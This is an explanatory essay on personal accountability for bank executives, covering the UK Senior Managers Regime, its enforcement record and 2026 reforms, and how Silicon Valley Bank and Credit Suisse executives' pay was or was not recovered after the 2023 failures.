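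The Financial Services Authority punished one executive, Peter Cummings, who had run the corporate division. It banned him for life and fined him £500,000, its largest fine for management failings at that time (Moore, 2012, *Banker who left HBOS needing bailout is fined £500,000*). His division lost about £25 billion. The Commission put the main responsibility on the chairman, Lord Stevenson, and the two successive chief executives, Sir James Crosby and Andy Hornby. When it reported in April 2013, none of them had faced any regulatory sanction.

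Andrew Green, a barrister who reviewed these decisions in 2015, pointed out that the regulator had investigated only Cummings, so it was highly unlikely to punish anyone else. He told MPs on the Treasury Committee that enforcement staff had a "very negative approach" to cases against senior bankers and judged their chances of winning before gathering the evidence. Cummings was probably the easiest target because he had run a single division, whereas a chairman or chief executive could blame the board or their subordinates.

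The Commission found that top bankers across the industry claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decisions, and that regulators could rarely get through what it called an "accountability firewall". Under the old rules, the Approved Persons Regime, regulators mostly vetted people when they took up a post. The rules did not require banks to record clearly what each person was responsible for, and they did not cover many of the people involved in manipulating LIBOR.

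### From the Commission to the Act

The Commission wanted each bank to assign every key activity and risk to a named senior person, who would stay responsible even after delegating the work or giving the decision to a committee. Responsibilities had to match who really held power in the bank, and people could share them only where they came with a position, such as a seat on the board. Anyone leaving a post would write a handover certificate warning their successor of known problems.

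The government had suggested a simpler approach, a presumption that directors of a failed bank should not run another one. The Commission thought this would discourage capable people from joining the board of a struggling bank, and might lead the real decision-makers to avoid the title of director. The presumption would probably not have applied to HBOS. The Commission also doubted that bankers could police themselves through a professional body, which it expected to take at least a generation to become effective.

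Parliament adopted much of the plan in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. The new regime began on 7 March 2016 for banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms, and the government later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

### The parts of the regime

A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager. HM Treasury's *Post Legislative Scrutiny* (2021) sets out the procedure. The bank first satisfies itself that the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty as well as competence, and then applies for approval. The regulator can refuse, or it can approve the person for a limited time or on conditions. At least once a year, the bank must also consider whether the regulator might have grounds to withdraw approval.

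The requirement covers the chief executive, the heads of finance, risk and internal audit, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn noted in 2015 that it also covers anyone who runs a business area large enough to endanger the bank, even if that person reports to another senior manager. Managers based abroad also need approval if they do one of these jobs for the British firm.

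Each application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that the candidate will manage. The bank must send the regulator a new version whenever those responsibilities change significantly. It must also keep a responsibilities map, which describes the whole bank's management and reporting lines. Comparing the map with the statements should reveal any activity that nobody has accepted responsibility for.

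Banks can mostly choose how to divide up their business, but the regulators publish a list of prescribed responsibilities that every bank must give to a senior manager. These include protecting the independence of internal audit and making sure the bank complies with the regime. Without such a list, a bank could leave out duties that no manager wants.

Below the senior managers, the bank itself must certify employees who could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. This group includes traders and other material risk takers, as well as staff who submit figures for benchmarks such as LIBOR. The bank checks each person's competence, training and character, and issues a certificate that lasts 12 months.

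Conduct rules require all staff, except those in support jobs such as catering, to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers must also keep effective control of their area, delegate only to suitable people and supervise what they delegate. A bank must tell the regulator if it suspends someone, dismisses them or claws back their pay for breaking these rules.

The government plans to repeal the statutory provisions on certification and on the details of statements of responsibilities, and to let the regulators write their own rules instead. It announced the plan in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), but needs a new Act of Parliament to carry it out.

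### What a regulator must prove

A regulator can punish a senior manager who personally broke a conduct rule or was knowingly involved in the bank's breach of its own obligations. These grounds are of little use against someone who says they knew nothing. The regime therefore added a duty of responsibility, which applies only to senior managers. A&O Shearman's *Individual Accountability* (2015) lists the four things a regulator must show:

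- the bank broke a regulatory requirement
- the person was a senior manager at the time
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred
- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it

The regulator has to show only that each of these is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. It has six years to act after it learns of the breach, twice as long as before. The list does not require the regulator to prove that the manager caused the breach. A&O Shearman thought a manager could still argue that they did not cause it, because the regulator must also decide that a penalty is appropriate in all the circumstances.

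A British senior manager who took reasonable steps to prevent a breach by the bank owes nothing if one occurs. Under double liability, by contrast, shareholders in a failed American bank had to pay even if they had done nothing wrong.

### A failed computer migration

Suppose a bank moves two million customers' accounts to a new computer system over a weekend. On Monday, many customers can't log in and some can see other people's accounts. The bank takes three weeks to fix the problems, and the regulator wants to know whether it can hold the chief operating officer responsible.

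| What the regulator must prove | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The bank broke a requirement | Test results and outage records show that it launched a system that was not ready |
| She was a senior manager at the time | The regulator approved her two years before the launch |
| She managed the activity | The map puts technology under her, and her statement names the migration |
| She did not take reasonable steps | Emails, minutes and progress reports show what she knew and did |

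The first three points should be fairly easy to prove. Before 2016, she could have replied that a supplier did the testing, a steering committee supervised it and the whole board approved the launch. These facts may still affect what the regulator could reasonably expect of her, but the migration remains her responsibility.

The argument would be about the steps she took. Suppose the plan called for a rehearsal with all two million accounts, but the supplier ran out of time and tested only 200,000. If she read this in a progress report and recommended the launch without asking whether the system could cope with ten times as many accounts, the regulator would have a strong case. If she had insisted on the full rehearsal, postponed the launch until the system passed, and prepared a way to switch back, she would probably have a good defence, even if a hidden fault still brought the system down.

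She might also have asked for a delay and been overruled by a chief executive who did not want to keep paying for the old system. Her written objection would be important evidence in her favour, and the regulator would have reason to examine the chief executive's conduct too. If she never had the power to stop the launch, the map was misleading. This is why the Commission wanted responsibilities to follow real power, but a regulator may find it hard to tell from a document whether they do.

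Because so much depends on records, A&O Shearman warned that managers might create long paper trails to protect themselves. Some of this paperwork is useful, because a manager who has to write down why a launch is safe may discover that it isn't. But a careless manager can collect signatures and reports without reading them.

### The dispute over the burden of proof

The regulator must prove that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps, so it will probably lose if the minutes of the crucial meeting are missing and witnesses disagree about whether the chief operating officer asked about the tests. Under the 2013 Act as Parliament first passed it, a senior manager was guilty of misconduct unless she could satisfy the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps, so the chief operating officer would probably have lost on the same evidence. The Commission had proposed this reversal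 of the burden of proof, but only for cases where the regulator had already completed a successful action against the bank.

The reversal never took effect. In October 2015 the Treasury announced that the present duty of responsibility would replace it. Kingsley Napley's *Holding individuals to account in financial services* quotes the Treasury's promise to change the commencement order so that the reversal would not begin with the rest of the regime in March 2016. Parliament then removed the reversal from the law, and the duty of responsibility came into force in May 2016, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Senior Manager Misconduct Provisions Come Into Force* (2016).

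The main official reason for dropping the reversed burden of proof was the plan to extend the regime to all financial firms. Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill Debate* (2016) records the argument made in the Commons. Most of the additional firms were small, so the reversal would be disproportionate for them, and keeping it for banks alone would raise questions of fairness and competition. The point about small firms is reasonable, but the one about fairness is weak, because rescuing the banks had cost taxpayers up to £133bn in cash at its peak, and banks already faced stricter rules than small firms on capital and pay.

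Supporters of the change also worried about recruitment. One told the Lords that foreigners held many of the most senior jobs in London and could often run the same business from New York (Hansard, *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill Debate*, 2015). Others might have stayed but demanded higher pay or insurance. However, Germany already had a similar presumption and had used it successfully against executives.

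Lord Brown, a retired judge, objected on principle that "it is for those who accuse to prove". Lord Sharkey replied that the minister who introduced the 2013 Act had certified that it complied with the European Convention on Human Rights. Lord Brown did not think that settled the matter, and said his argument rested mainly on British legal tradition. He accepted that the law sometimes allows exceptions.

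Some supporters argued that the regime would be tougher without the reversed burden of proof. According to Hansard, an opponent answered that, if so, senior bankers would be calling to ask for it to stay. City A.M.'s *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers* reported that the Bank of England said the change "makes little difference".

The Bank was probably right about cases with good records. When a regulator needs to show only that something is more likely than not, the burden of proof matters mainly if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, which may be common in a large bank several years after the event. The burden also affects which cases a regulator thinks worth opening, and the problems with enforcement at HBOS began at that stage.

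If investigators trace £2bn losses like the one in the first section's example to the executive responsible half the time, a penalty must exceed £27m to deter the gamble. If reversing the burden of proof raised that share to three-quarters, £17m would be enough. Nobody knows how much the reversal would have changed the share.

### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The Commission also proposed a crime of reckless misconduct in managing a bank. Parliament created a narrower one through the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, and it took effect on the same day as the rest of the regime. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Prosecutors must prove four things beyond reasonable doubt:

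- a senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how to run the business, or failed to take available steps to prevent it
- the manager knew at the time that the decision might cause the institution to fail
- the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position
- the decision did cause the failure

A manager can therefore commit the crime by voting with the rest of the board or by keeping quiet. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the crime covers banks and building societies incorporated in Britain, along with the largest investment firms. The failure of another such institution in the same group also counts.

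The Commission had wanted the crime to cover serious harm to customers as well. Under the Act, the chief operating officer could not be guilty of it unless the bank failed, however reckless she was about the migration.

The people who ran HBOS might have escaped conviction even if the law had existed at the time. The Commission found that they kept believing HBOS was a conservative bank, some of them for years after its rescue. A manager who sincerely believes there is no danger does not meet the second condition, however unreasonable that belief is. Prosecutors would also have had to identify a decision that caused the failure, but the losses came from three divisions and years of rapid growth.

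Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with the crime. They have had few opportunities to do so. HM Treasury reported in December 2021 that no bank or building society had become insolvent since the end of 2014. The lack of charges is therefore weak evidence about whether a prosecution could succeed.

The Commission knew that convictions would be difficult, but hoped that the risk of prison would make senior bankers pause for thought. Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, warned that this effect would weaken or disappear if prosecutors never brought a case, or brought one and lost. The easiest case to win might be against the head of a small bank, where one person takes most of the decisions. The Commission warned against prosecuting mainly such people, because their failures do much less harm.

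## The UK Senior Managers Regime: enforcement, effects and the 2026 reforms

British regulators have punished very few people under the Senior Managers Regime. The law lecturer Eleanore Hickman noted in *Reforming Bank Culture* that by early 2023, almost seven years after the regime began, regulators had imposed one penalty, a fine on the Barclays chief executive Jes Staley.

Investigations are more common. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that the regulator had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and that 16 were still open. Even if all 26 were senior managers, that is about one for every 300 senior posts the regulator oversees. Most cases that had led to action by then concerned conduct under the old rules. The count excludes the Financial Conduct Authority's own investigations.

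The table shows Staley's first case and two later ones.

| | Jes Staley, 2018 | Carlos Abarca, 2023 | Jes Staley, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Chief executive of Barclays | Chief information officer of TSB | Former chief executive of Barclays |
| Conduct | Tried to identify a whistleblower | Did not make sure a supplier was ready for a computer migration | Let Barclays mislead the regulator about his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein |
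| Main failing | Lack of due skill, care and diligence | Lack of reasonable steps to make his area comply | Lack of integrity |
| Fine | £642,000 | £81,620 | £1.1m |
| Ban from senior posts | No | No | Yes |

### Two cases against Jes Staley

In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising one of its employees, and Staley asked the bank's security staff to find out who had sent them. The regulators decided that he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the matter. They fined him, making him the first person punished under the regime, according to a lawyer's commentary on Mondaq. He also lost £500,000 of his bonus but kept his job. Hickman calls the fine inadequate because it was only a fraction of Staley's yearly pay.

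The second case began in 2019, when the Financial Conduct Authority asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Barclays replied, in a letter Staley had approved, that the two men had not been close and had last been in contact well before he joined the bank in late 2015. Emails later showed a close friendship and much more recent contact. Staley left Barclays in 2021. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulators, upheld his ban from senior posts in finance but set the fine at £1.1m instead of the £1.8m the regulator had wanted.

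Staley lost far more through the pay rules than through either fine. In 2023 Barclays announced that he would not receive bonuses and share awards worth up to £17.8m, about 16 times the later fine. The bank had frozen his unvested awards during the investigation, so it did not have to sue him to recover money already paid.

Both cases concerned things that Staley personally did or approved. The Parliamentary Commission had worried more about executives who did nothing while their part of the bank went wrong, and the case against Abarca is closer to that concern.

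### The TSB migration

In April 2018 TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system over a weekend. Many of them could not use their accounts properly, and the bank took until December to return to normal. The system's operator, SABIS, belonged to TSB's Spanish parent company and relied on dozens of suppliers of its own. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Abarca had not ensured that TSB properly reassessed what SABIS could handle or got enough assurance that it was ready.

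The regime worked here much as its designers intended, since Abarca could not escape responsibility by blaming a supplier. But the regulator used a conduct rule that applied to him personally, so the case did not test the separate duty of responsibility that had replaced the reversed burden of proof.

The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65m, about 600 times Abarca's penalty. Hickman argues that companies are more attractive targets for the Financial Conduct Authority because they have more money and a case is less personal for them. TSB's shareholder, rather than the people who ran the migration, ultimately bore the larger fine.

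A penalty the size of Abarca's is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a hasty launch has a 30% chance of failing and the regulator fines the responsible manager after half of such failures. The manager's expected fine is then about £12,000. A bonus of £17,500 for launching on time would outweigh it, even if the bank cancelled the bonus after a failure.

Managers may fear the investigation more than the fine. Abarca's penalty came five years after the migration, and a manager under investigation for that long would presumably struggle to get another senior job in banking.

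### Prevention without punishment

Hickman worries that someone tempted by large rewards will not fear a regulator that opens few cases and imposes small fines. She also considers whether sanctions may be rare because the regime prevents misconduct. *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, by Hickman and Brener, reported interviews with senior people in the industry eight years after the regime began. The interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement meant that the regime had failed.

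The Prudential Regulation Authority relies mainly on supervision. When its staff find a problem at a bank, they increasingly ask the bank to name the senior manager who will fix it. The regulator's head, Sam Woods, told bankers in 2018 that it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each of its priorities. In a 2019 internal survey, around 70% of supervisors said that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

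This could change behaviour even without fines. A manager who knows that the regulator will ask her about a problem next quarter has a reason to deal with it now. She will also need the regulator's approval for her next senior post. In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications for approval and withdrew 98. The regulator had never formally refused one, but firms probably withdrew some because they expected a refusal.

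The number of sanctions can't show whether the regime deters misconduct, because regulators would impose few penalties if managers behaved well or if the regulators were timid. It would help to know how many serious failures the regulators could have pursued but didn't. TSB's migration shows that naming a responsible manager does not always prevent a failure, but one case can't show how many other failures the regime prevented.

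More punishment would not necessarily help either. Keller and Kokkinis (2022), in *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, argue that too little or overly harsh enforcement can damage a firm's culture. If managers think regulators will apply the rules rigidly, firms may concentrate on ticking boxes and treat compliance as proof of good conduct.

### What managers say has changed

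The most detailed evidence on behaviour comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority's evaluation. In early 2020 the regulator sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. It also interviewed practitioners, advisers and supervisors.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Senior managers who saw better behaviour across the industry | 94% |
| Senior managers who saw better working practices in themselves and close colleagues | 83% |
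| Firms that found it easier, at least occasionally, to hold individuals to account | 94% |
| Firms that thought the industry had become more averse to risk | About 50% |
| Firms that had no difficulty filling senior posts because of the regime | 83% |

The regulator advised caution because it was asking firms it regulates. The senior managers behind the 94% figure were also responsible for introducing the regime at their own firms, so they were partly judging their own work. Some of the firms' practical examples are more convincing, such as better handovers between managers, which the Commission had specifically wanted.

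UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions a year earlier. It concluded that the regime had made senior managers focus on their responsibilities and made banks more cautious about risk, but it found less evidence of change among other staff. According to the commentary on Mondaq, it was too early to draw major conclusions.

Employees gave a more modest assessment. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked staff at its member firms whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Most of these employees had no role in running the regime, which makes their answers more useful than the managers'. But the first survey was in the year the regime began, so the results can't show whether opinion was already improving, and the group of staff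 surveyed also changed over time.

### Measured changes

These surveys and interviews record opinions about conduct. They do not measure whether banks made safer loans, lost less money or became less likely to fail, and they do not compare firms under the regime with similar firms outside it.

The evaluation did look at pay cuts. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents after which they cut a responsible person's variable pay. That is more than the lack of public cases would suggest, although the figure doesn't separate malus from cuts to bonuses that banks had not yet awarded. The Prudential Regulation Authority could not confirm that the Senior Managers Regime had led to larger or more frequent cuts.

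In the regime's first four and a half years, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 16 notices that a firm had disciplined a senior manager for breaking a conduct rule, for example by cutting pay, and 104 such notices about certified staff. The regulator called these numbers modest. Banks may often have cut pay without deciding that the person had broken a rule, which would spare both sides an awkward entry on that person's record.

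The regime was introduced in stages, so firms covered later could serve as a control group for banks. It covered banks from March 2016 but did not cover most firms regulated only by the Financial Conduct Authority until December 2019. A difference-in-differences study could compare the two groups over the years in between. Insurers would make a poorer control group because their senior managers were under a similar regime from 2016.

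Such a study would still face two problems. Britain voted to leave the European Union three months after the regime began, and the vote affected large banks differently from small financial advisers. Regulators also lengthened bonus deferral in 2016 for many of the same bankers, so a fall in risk could have come from either reform.

### Caution, paperwork and recruitment

Half the firms in the 2020 survey thought the regime had increased risk aversion. Some of this caution may be a success, because the Commission wanted bankers to be more careful with other people's money. But it would be harmful if managers turned down sensible loans or new products because a failure might lead to an investigation. Some firms attributed part of the caution to uncertainty about what records they had to keep.

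Some of the people Hickman and Brener interviewed thought that managers now took decisions more conscientiously and recorded their reasons more clearly. Others described a "cover your back" mentality in which managers called in lawyers or avoided risk altogether.

Fear of lawsuits may also have made references less informative. A firm that hires a senior manager must ask previous employers about the person's conduct over the past six years, so that people with bad records can't simply move to another bank. Interviewees, particularly lawyers, told Hickman and Brener that employees may sue over unfavourable comments, and that some firms therefore write vague references. In the 2020 survey, 85% of firms found the references they received mostly or always good enough, but a firm can't easily tell what a former employer has left out.

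The evidence that personal accountability drives people away from senior posts is mixed. Most firms reported no trouble recruiting in 2020, though some found it hard to hire heads of operations, who answer for a very wide range of activities. Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally saw little effect on recruitment and did not support reports that candidates demanded "danger money". But some thought the regime put off potential non-executive directors, who oversee a company without running it and have less to gain from taking the risk.

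Several firms told HM Treasury in 2025 that the regime deterred foreign candidates, particularly Americans. They also complained about British deferral rules, slow approvals and difficulty getting references and criminal records checks from abroad. These firms were asking for lighter rules, so they had a reason to emphasise such problems. But surveys of people already in senior posts miss anyone who decided not to apply.

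### Australia joins responsibility to pay

In Britain, the rules on named responsibility and bonus deferral developed separately. The 2020 evaluation found that the regulator's policy documents did not fully connect them, and suggested making the link clearer. Australia put both in one law with its Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which first applied to the largest banks in July 2018. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and extended to insurers and pension funds a year later.

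Under the current law, each accountable executive must act with honesty, integrity and due skill, and take reasonable steps to prevent serious failures in their area. The firm must defer at least 40% of the executive's variable pay for at least four years, with an exemption for small amounts. If the executive fails to meet these duties, the firm must cut their variable pay in proportion to the breach.

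For many executives, this puts more money at risk than the British minimum does. Suppose a manager gets a bonus worth £300,000 every year. Both countries require the firm to defer £120,000 of it, but a British bank can release a quarter of that after each year, while an Australian one must hold all of it for four years. Just after the yearly award, a long-serving manager has £300,000 unvested in Britain and £480,000 in Australia, both several times Abarca's fine.

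The Australian regulators can also disqualify executives, but the law sets no direct fine for breaching these personal duties, so the regime depends heavily on firms being willing to cut their own executives' pay. Hickman and Brener report that the Australian rules have had some success in changing culture but have drawn complaints about paperwork and fear similar to those in Britain. Linking duties to pay has therefore not avoided these side effects.

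### The rule changes of April 2026

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. They began with changes that did not need a new law. Most took effect on 24 April 2026, with others following in July and September. The law firm HFW describes the details in *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
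| Covering an unexpected senior vacancy | The firm had 12 weeks to apply for approval and receive it | The firm has 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides |
| Reporting changes in managers' responsibilities | The firm had to report each significant change | The firm has up to six months and need send only the latest version |
| Replying to a request for a reference | Six weeks | Four weeks |
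| Staff with overlapping certified roles | The firm had to certify the person for each role | One certification can cover overlapping roles |
| Size thresholds for the strictest requirements | Set in 2019 | Many are 30% higher |

The changes to certification remove about 15% of certified roles, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (2026). Most of these measures seem unlikely to weaken accountability much. A four-week limit on references may even strengthen it, because a hiring firm will learn about a candidate's record sooner.

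The six-month limit carries more risk. Suppose a bank moves responsibility for a computer migration from one manager to a second in January and to a third in May. If it reports only the latest version, the regulator may never receive a document that names the second manager. If the project later turns out to have gone wrong in March, investigators would have to rely on the bank's internal records to establish who was responsible, a question the regime was meant to settle in advance.

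### The Bill and the proposals of October 2026

The larger changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. By 27 November it had passed the Lords and was before the Commons, as UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) records.

The Bill would remove certification from the statute book and let regulators decide which senior appointments need their approval in advance. It would also shorten the deadline for approving senior managers from three months to two. The shorter deadline would make little difference, because the Financial Conduct Authority already decides 94.7% of applications within two months and the Prudential Regulation Authority 98%.

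The regulators began consulting on how they would use the Bill before it had passed. On 22 October 2026 they proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would still have to check that staff are competent and suitable. The Financial Conduct Authority estimates that the proposals would save firms £229.9m a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them. Replies are due by 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to bring in the new rules in the second half of that year. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers, wants them to move faster, according to Recamara's *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (2026).

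Firms told HM Treasury that yearly certification meant thousands of assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. Yet in their regulator's 2020 survey, 86% of firms said certification was mostly or always effective in improving behaviour. Firms could have been honest both times, since a useful check may still be too burdensome, but the contrast is another reason not to rely heavily on the survey responses.

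The Financial Conduct Authority accepts that less oversight could increase risk by leaving regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. For most staff below senior manager level, firms would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and could take up to 14 months to report it. In 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority already thought it received few reports.

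The projected savings are small compared with the cost of a large bank failure. Bad loans in HBOS's corporate division alone cost about £25bn, more than 100 years of those savings. If the lighter rules raised the annual chance of such a loss by one percentage point, the expected cost would exceed the savings. Ending certification for junior staff seems unlikely to raise the risk that much, because the people who ran HBOS would still count as senior managers.

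The Treasury has proposed replacing approval with notification for some senior posts, so that a firm would vet the candidate itself and then tell the regulator about the appointment. The duty of responsibility and the conduct rules would still apply to anyone appointed this way. But some respondents to the Treasury's consultation feared that a local firm might appoint an unsuitable person under pressure from its group's headquarters, and lawyers gave a similar warning in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. Regulators could still require particular firms to seek approval for these posts, but they would need to identify the firms of concern in advance.

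## The 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Two large banks failed within ten days of each other in March 2023, testing the post-2008 rules. Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology start-ups, faced few binding rules on executive pay because regulators had never finished the rule that section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had deferred bonuses for years and paid much of them in its own shares.

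### A bet on low interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank's deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and the bank put much of the money into long-dated government and mortgage-backed bonds. These bonds rarely default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.6% a year is worth about $81 once similar new bonds pay 4%. An owner who holds the bond for all ten years still gets $100 back, but a bank's depositors may want their money sooner.

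By the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15bn in market value, nearly as much as its $16bn of shareholders' capital. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21bn of its other bonds at a loss of $1.8bn and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42bn the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

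The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed the failure that spring and found that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and return on equity, with no measure of risk. Buying long-dated bonds raised both immediately. If a bank with $10bn of capital moves $10bn from cash paying 0.1% into bonds paying 1.6%, its yearly profit rises by $150m and its return on equity by 1.5 percentage points before tax. Accounting rules let the bank record the bonds it planned to keep at roughly what it had paid, so when their value later fell, this did not reduce the profits that determined bonuses.

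Because the same accounting rules never required the bank to correct its accounts, America's clawback laws did not cover the executives' pay. Shareholders, including Norway's central bank, are suing over what the bank told investors, and in August 2026 a judge let them add claims against the bank's auditor, KPMG, according to their law firm's page *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation*.

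### Bonuses on the last day

Silicon Valley Bank paid senior executives millions of dollars in bonuses for 2022 on the day it failed, according to Bank Director's *What Silicon Valley Bank's Failure Means for Incentive Compensation*. Eleven days earlier, its chief executive, Greg Becker, sold $3.6m of shares. He had arranged the sale in January under a trading plan, which lets executives schedule sales in advance to avoid accusations of insider dealing. On the day of his sale, an SEC rule took effect that makes executives wait at least 90 days between adopting such a plan and selling, but it covered only new plans. The sale is weak evidence that Becker saw the collapse coming, since executives often sell shares on a schedule and the shares he kept soon became worthless.

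The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which took over Silicon Valley Bank, had no simple way to recover this money. The Dodd-Frank Act lets it take back two years' pay from executives who were substantially responsible for a failure, but only if it winds up the company under a special procedure for systemically important firms. The FDIC handled Silicon Valley Bank under the ordinary law on bank failures, which gives it no equivalent power. It could seek fines and bans, or sue for damages and prove fault in court.

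Senators from both parties tried to close this gap within months. Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley proposed requiring the FDIC to reclaim up to five years' pay from executives of failed banks. A milder bill, the RECOUP Act, would have allowed the FDIC to reclaim two years' pay, including bonuses and profits from selling the bank's shares. The Senate Banking Committee approved the RECOUP Act 21 to 2 in June 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed a replacement.

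### The case against the executives

The FDIC sued 17 former Silicon Valley Bank officers and directors in January 2025. That October, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the FDIC had sufficiently alleged their failure to manage interest-rate and other risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025). The suit does not appear to have reached trial.

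Another judge has already found former executives negligent, in a case in which they were not defendants. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company went bankrupt, and a trust acting for its creditors demanded about $1.7bn from the FDIC for money the parent had kept at the bank. The FDIC replied that the parent had contributed to the mismanagement. According to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the FDIC alleged that the parent caused the bank to buy billions of dollars of long-dated bonds at low interest rates, sell its hedges against rising rates and pay a $294m dividend.

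In February 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled that the court could judge the officers by ordinary negligence, as Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) reports. Under this standard, the court compares the officers' conduct with what a reasonably careful person would have done, so it resembles the British test of reasonable steps. California law gives directors more protection through the business judgment rule, under which courts generally do not second-guess decisions made in good faith and on reasonable information.

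After a trial that ended in July, Freeman found that the executives, encouraged by the board, had negligently taken excessive interest-rate and liquidity risks (PYMNTS, *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC*). She accepted an expert's evidence that the bank had lost at least $4.52bn on its securities as a result (Octus).

The parent's creditors therefore bear the $1.71bn loss, and the executives pay nothing under the decision. The executives were not parties to that case, so the FDIC will probably have to prove their negligence again before Judge Wise. Even if it wins, it is unlikely to collect close to the full $4.52bn, which is about $266m for each of the 17 people. Any settlement will probably depend on how much insurance they have.

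### What Credit Suisse's bankers lost

Credit Suisse lost a total of CHF 2.1bn over its last ten financial years and awarded more than CHF 33bn in variable pay over the same period, according to *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. In 2021 the bank lost heavily when Archegos, an investment firm it had financed, collapsed. Credit Suisse planned CHF 2.5bn of variable pay for that year and cut this to CHF 2.0bn only under pressure from FINMA. For 2022, when it lost CHF 7.3bn, it awarded CHF 1.0bn, along with CHF 350m to persuade key staff to stay and up to CHF 500m more if the bank met strategic targets.

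Credit Suisse had nevertheless deferred a great deal of pay. By the time the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy the bank for CHF 0.76 a share in March 2023, most of that pay had lost its value. The table draws on a Swiss finance ministry factsheet, *Federal Council measures concerning variable remuneration at Credit Suisse/UBS*.

| Deferred pay of all Credit Suisse staff | Amount |
|---|---|
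| Value when the bank awarded it | CHF 2,760m |
| Loss from the fall in the share price | about CHF 2,125m |
| Value left at CHF 0.76 a share | CHF 635m |
| Amount the government cancelled or cut | CHF 50–60m |

Senior staff at Credit Suisse also held awards modelled on the bank's AT1 bonds, debt that can lose all its value in a rescue. FINMA wrote off about CHF 16bn of these bonds during the takeover, and the staff awards, reportedly worth about $400m, also became worthless.

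The government cancelled all outstanding variable pay for the executive board, half for the next level of managers and a quarter for the level below. Just over 1,000 people lost an average of about CHF 55,000 each. The ministry spared other staff because it feared that the best would leave. It also had no legal power to order the repayment of bonuses already paid, and could only tell Credit Suisse to look into recovering them.

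### The courts reverse each other

Twelve of the managers appealed, none of them from the executive board. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in their favour in 2025. Swiss law allows the government to restrict bonuses "for the duration" of state aid, and the court took this to mean only a temporary freeze. All the aid had ended by August 2023. The court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3655/2023* (2025) adds that the government and UBS had not shown that any of the twelve caused excessive risks through wrongful conduct, although the law did not require this for cutting pay.

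The Federal Supreme Court overturned the ruling in September 2026. It held that "for the duration" limits when the government may act, not how long its measures last, according to Corriere del Ticino's *La revoca dei bonus ai dirigenti di Credit Suisse* (2026). In proposing the law, the government had wanted to stop public money from paying for inappropriate bonuses, including those from earlier years in which the trouble began. The court also rejected the managers' argument that the cuts were a punishment. It found that the bank's repayment of the emergency loans made no difference, according to La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026).

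The Swiss power therefore works somewhat like double liability at the old American banks, because the rescue itself triggers it and nobody has to prove fault. However, it applies only to unpaid bonuses, which may be worth little by the time of a rescue.

The Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2025 that FINMA had no legal basis for writing off the bonds (*Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025), but the case was still pending a year later, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

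### Why the deferred shares did not prevent the losses

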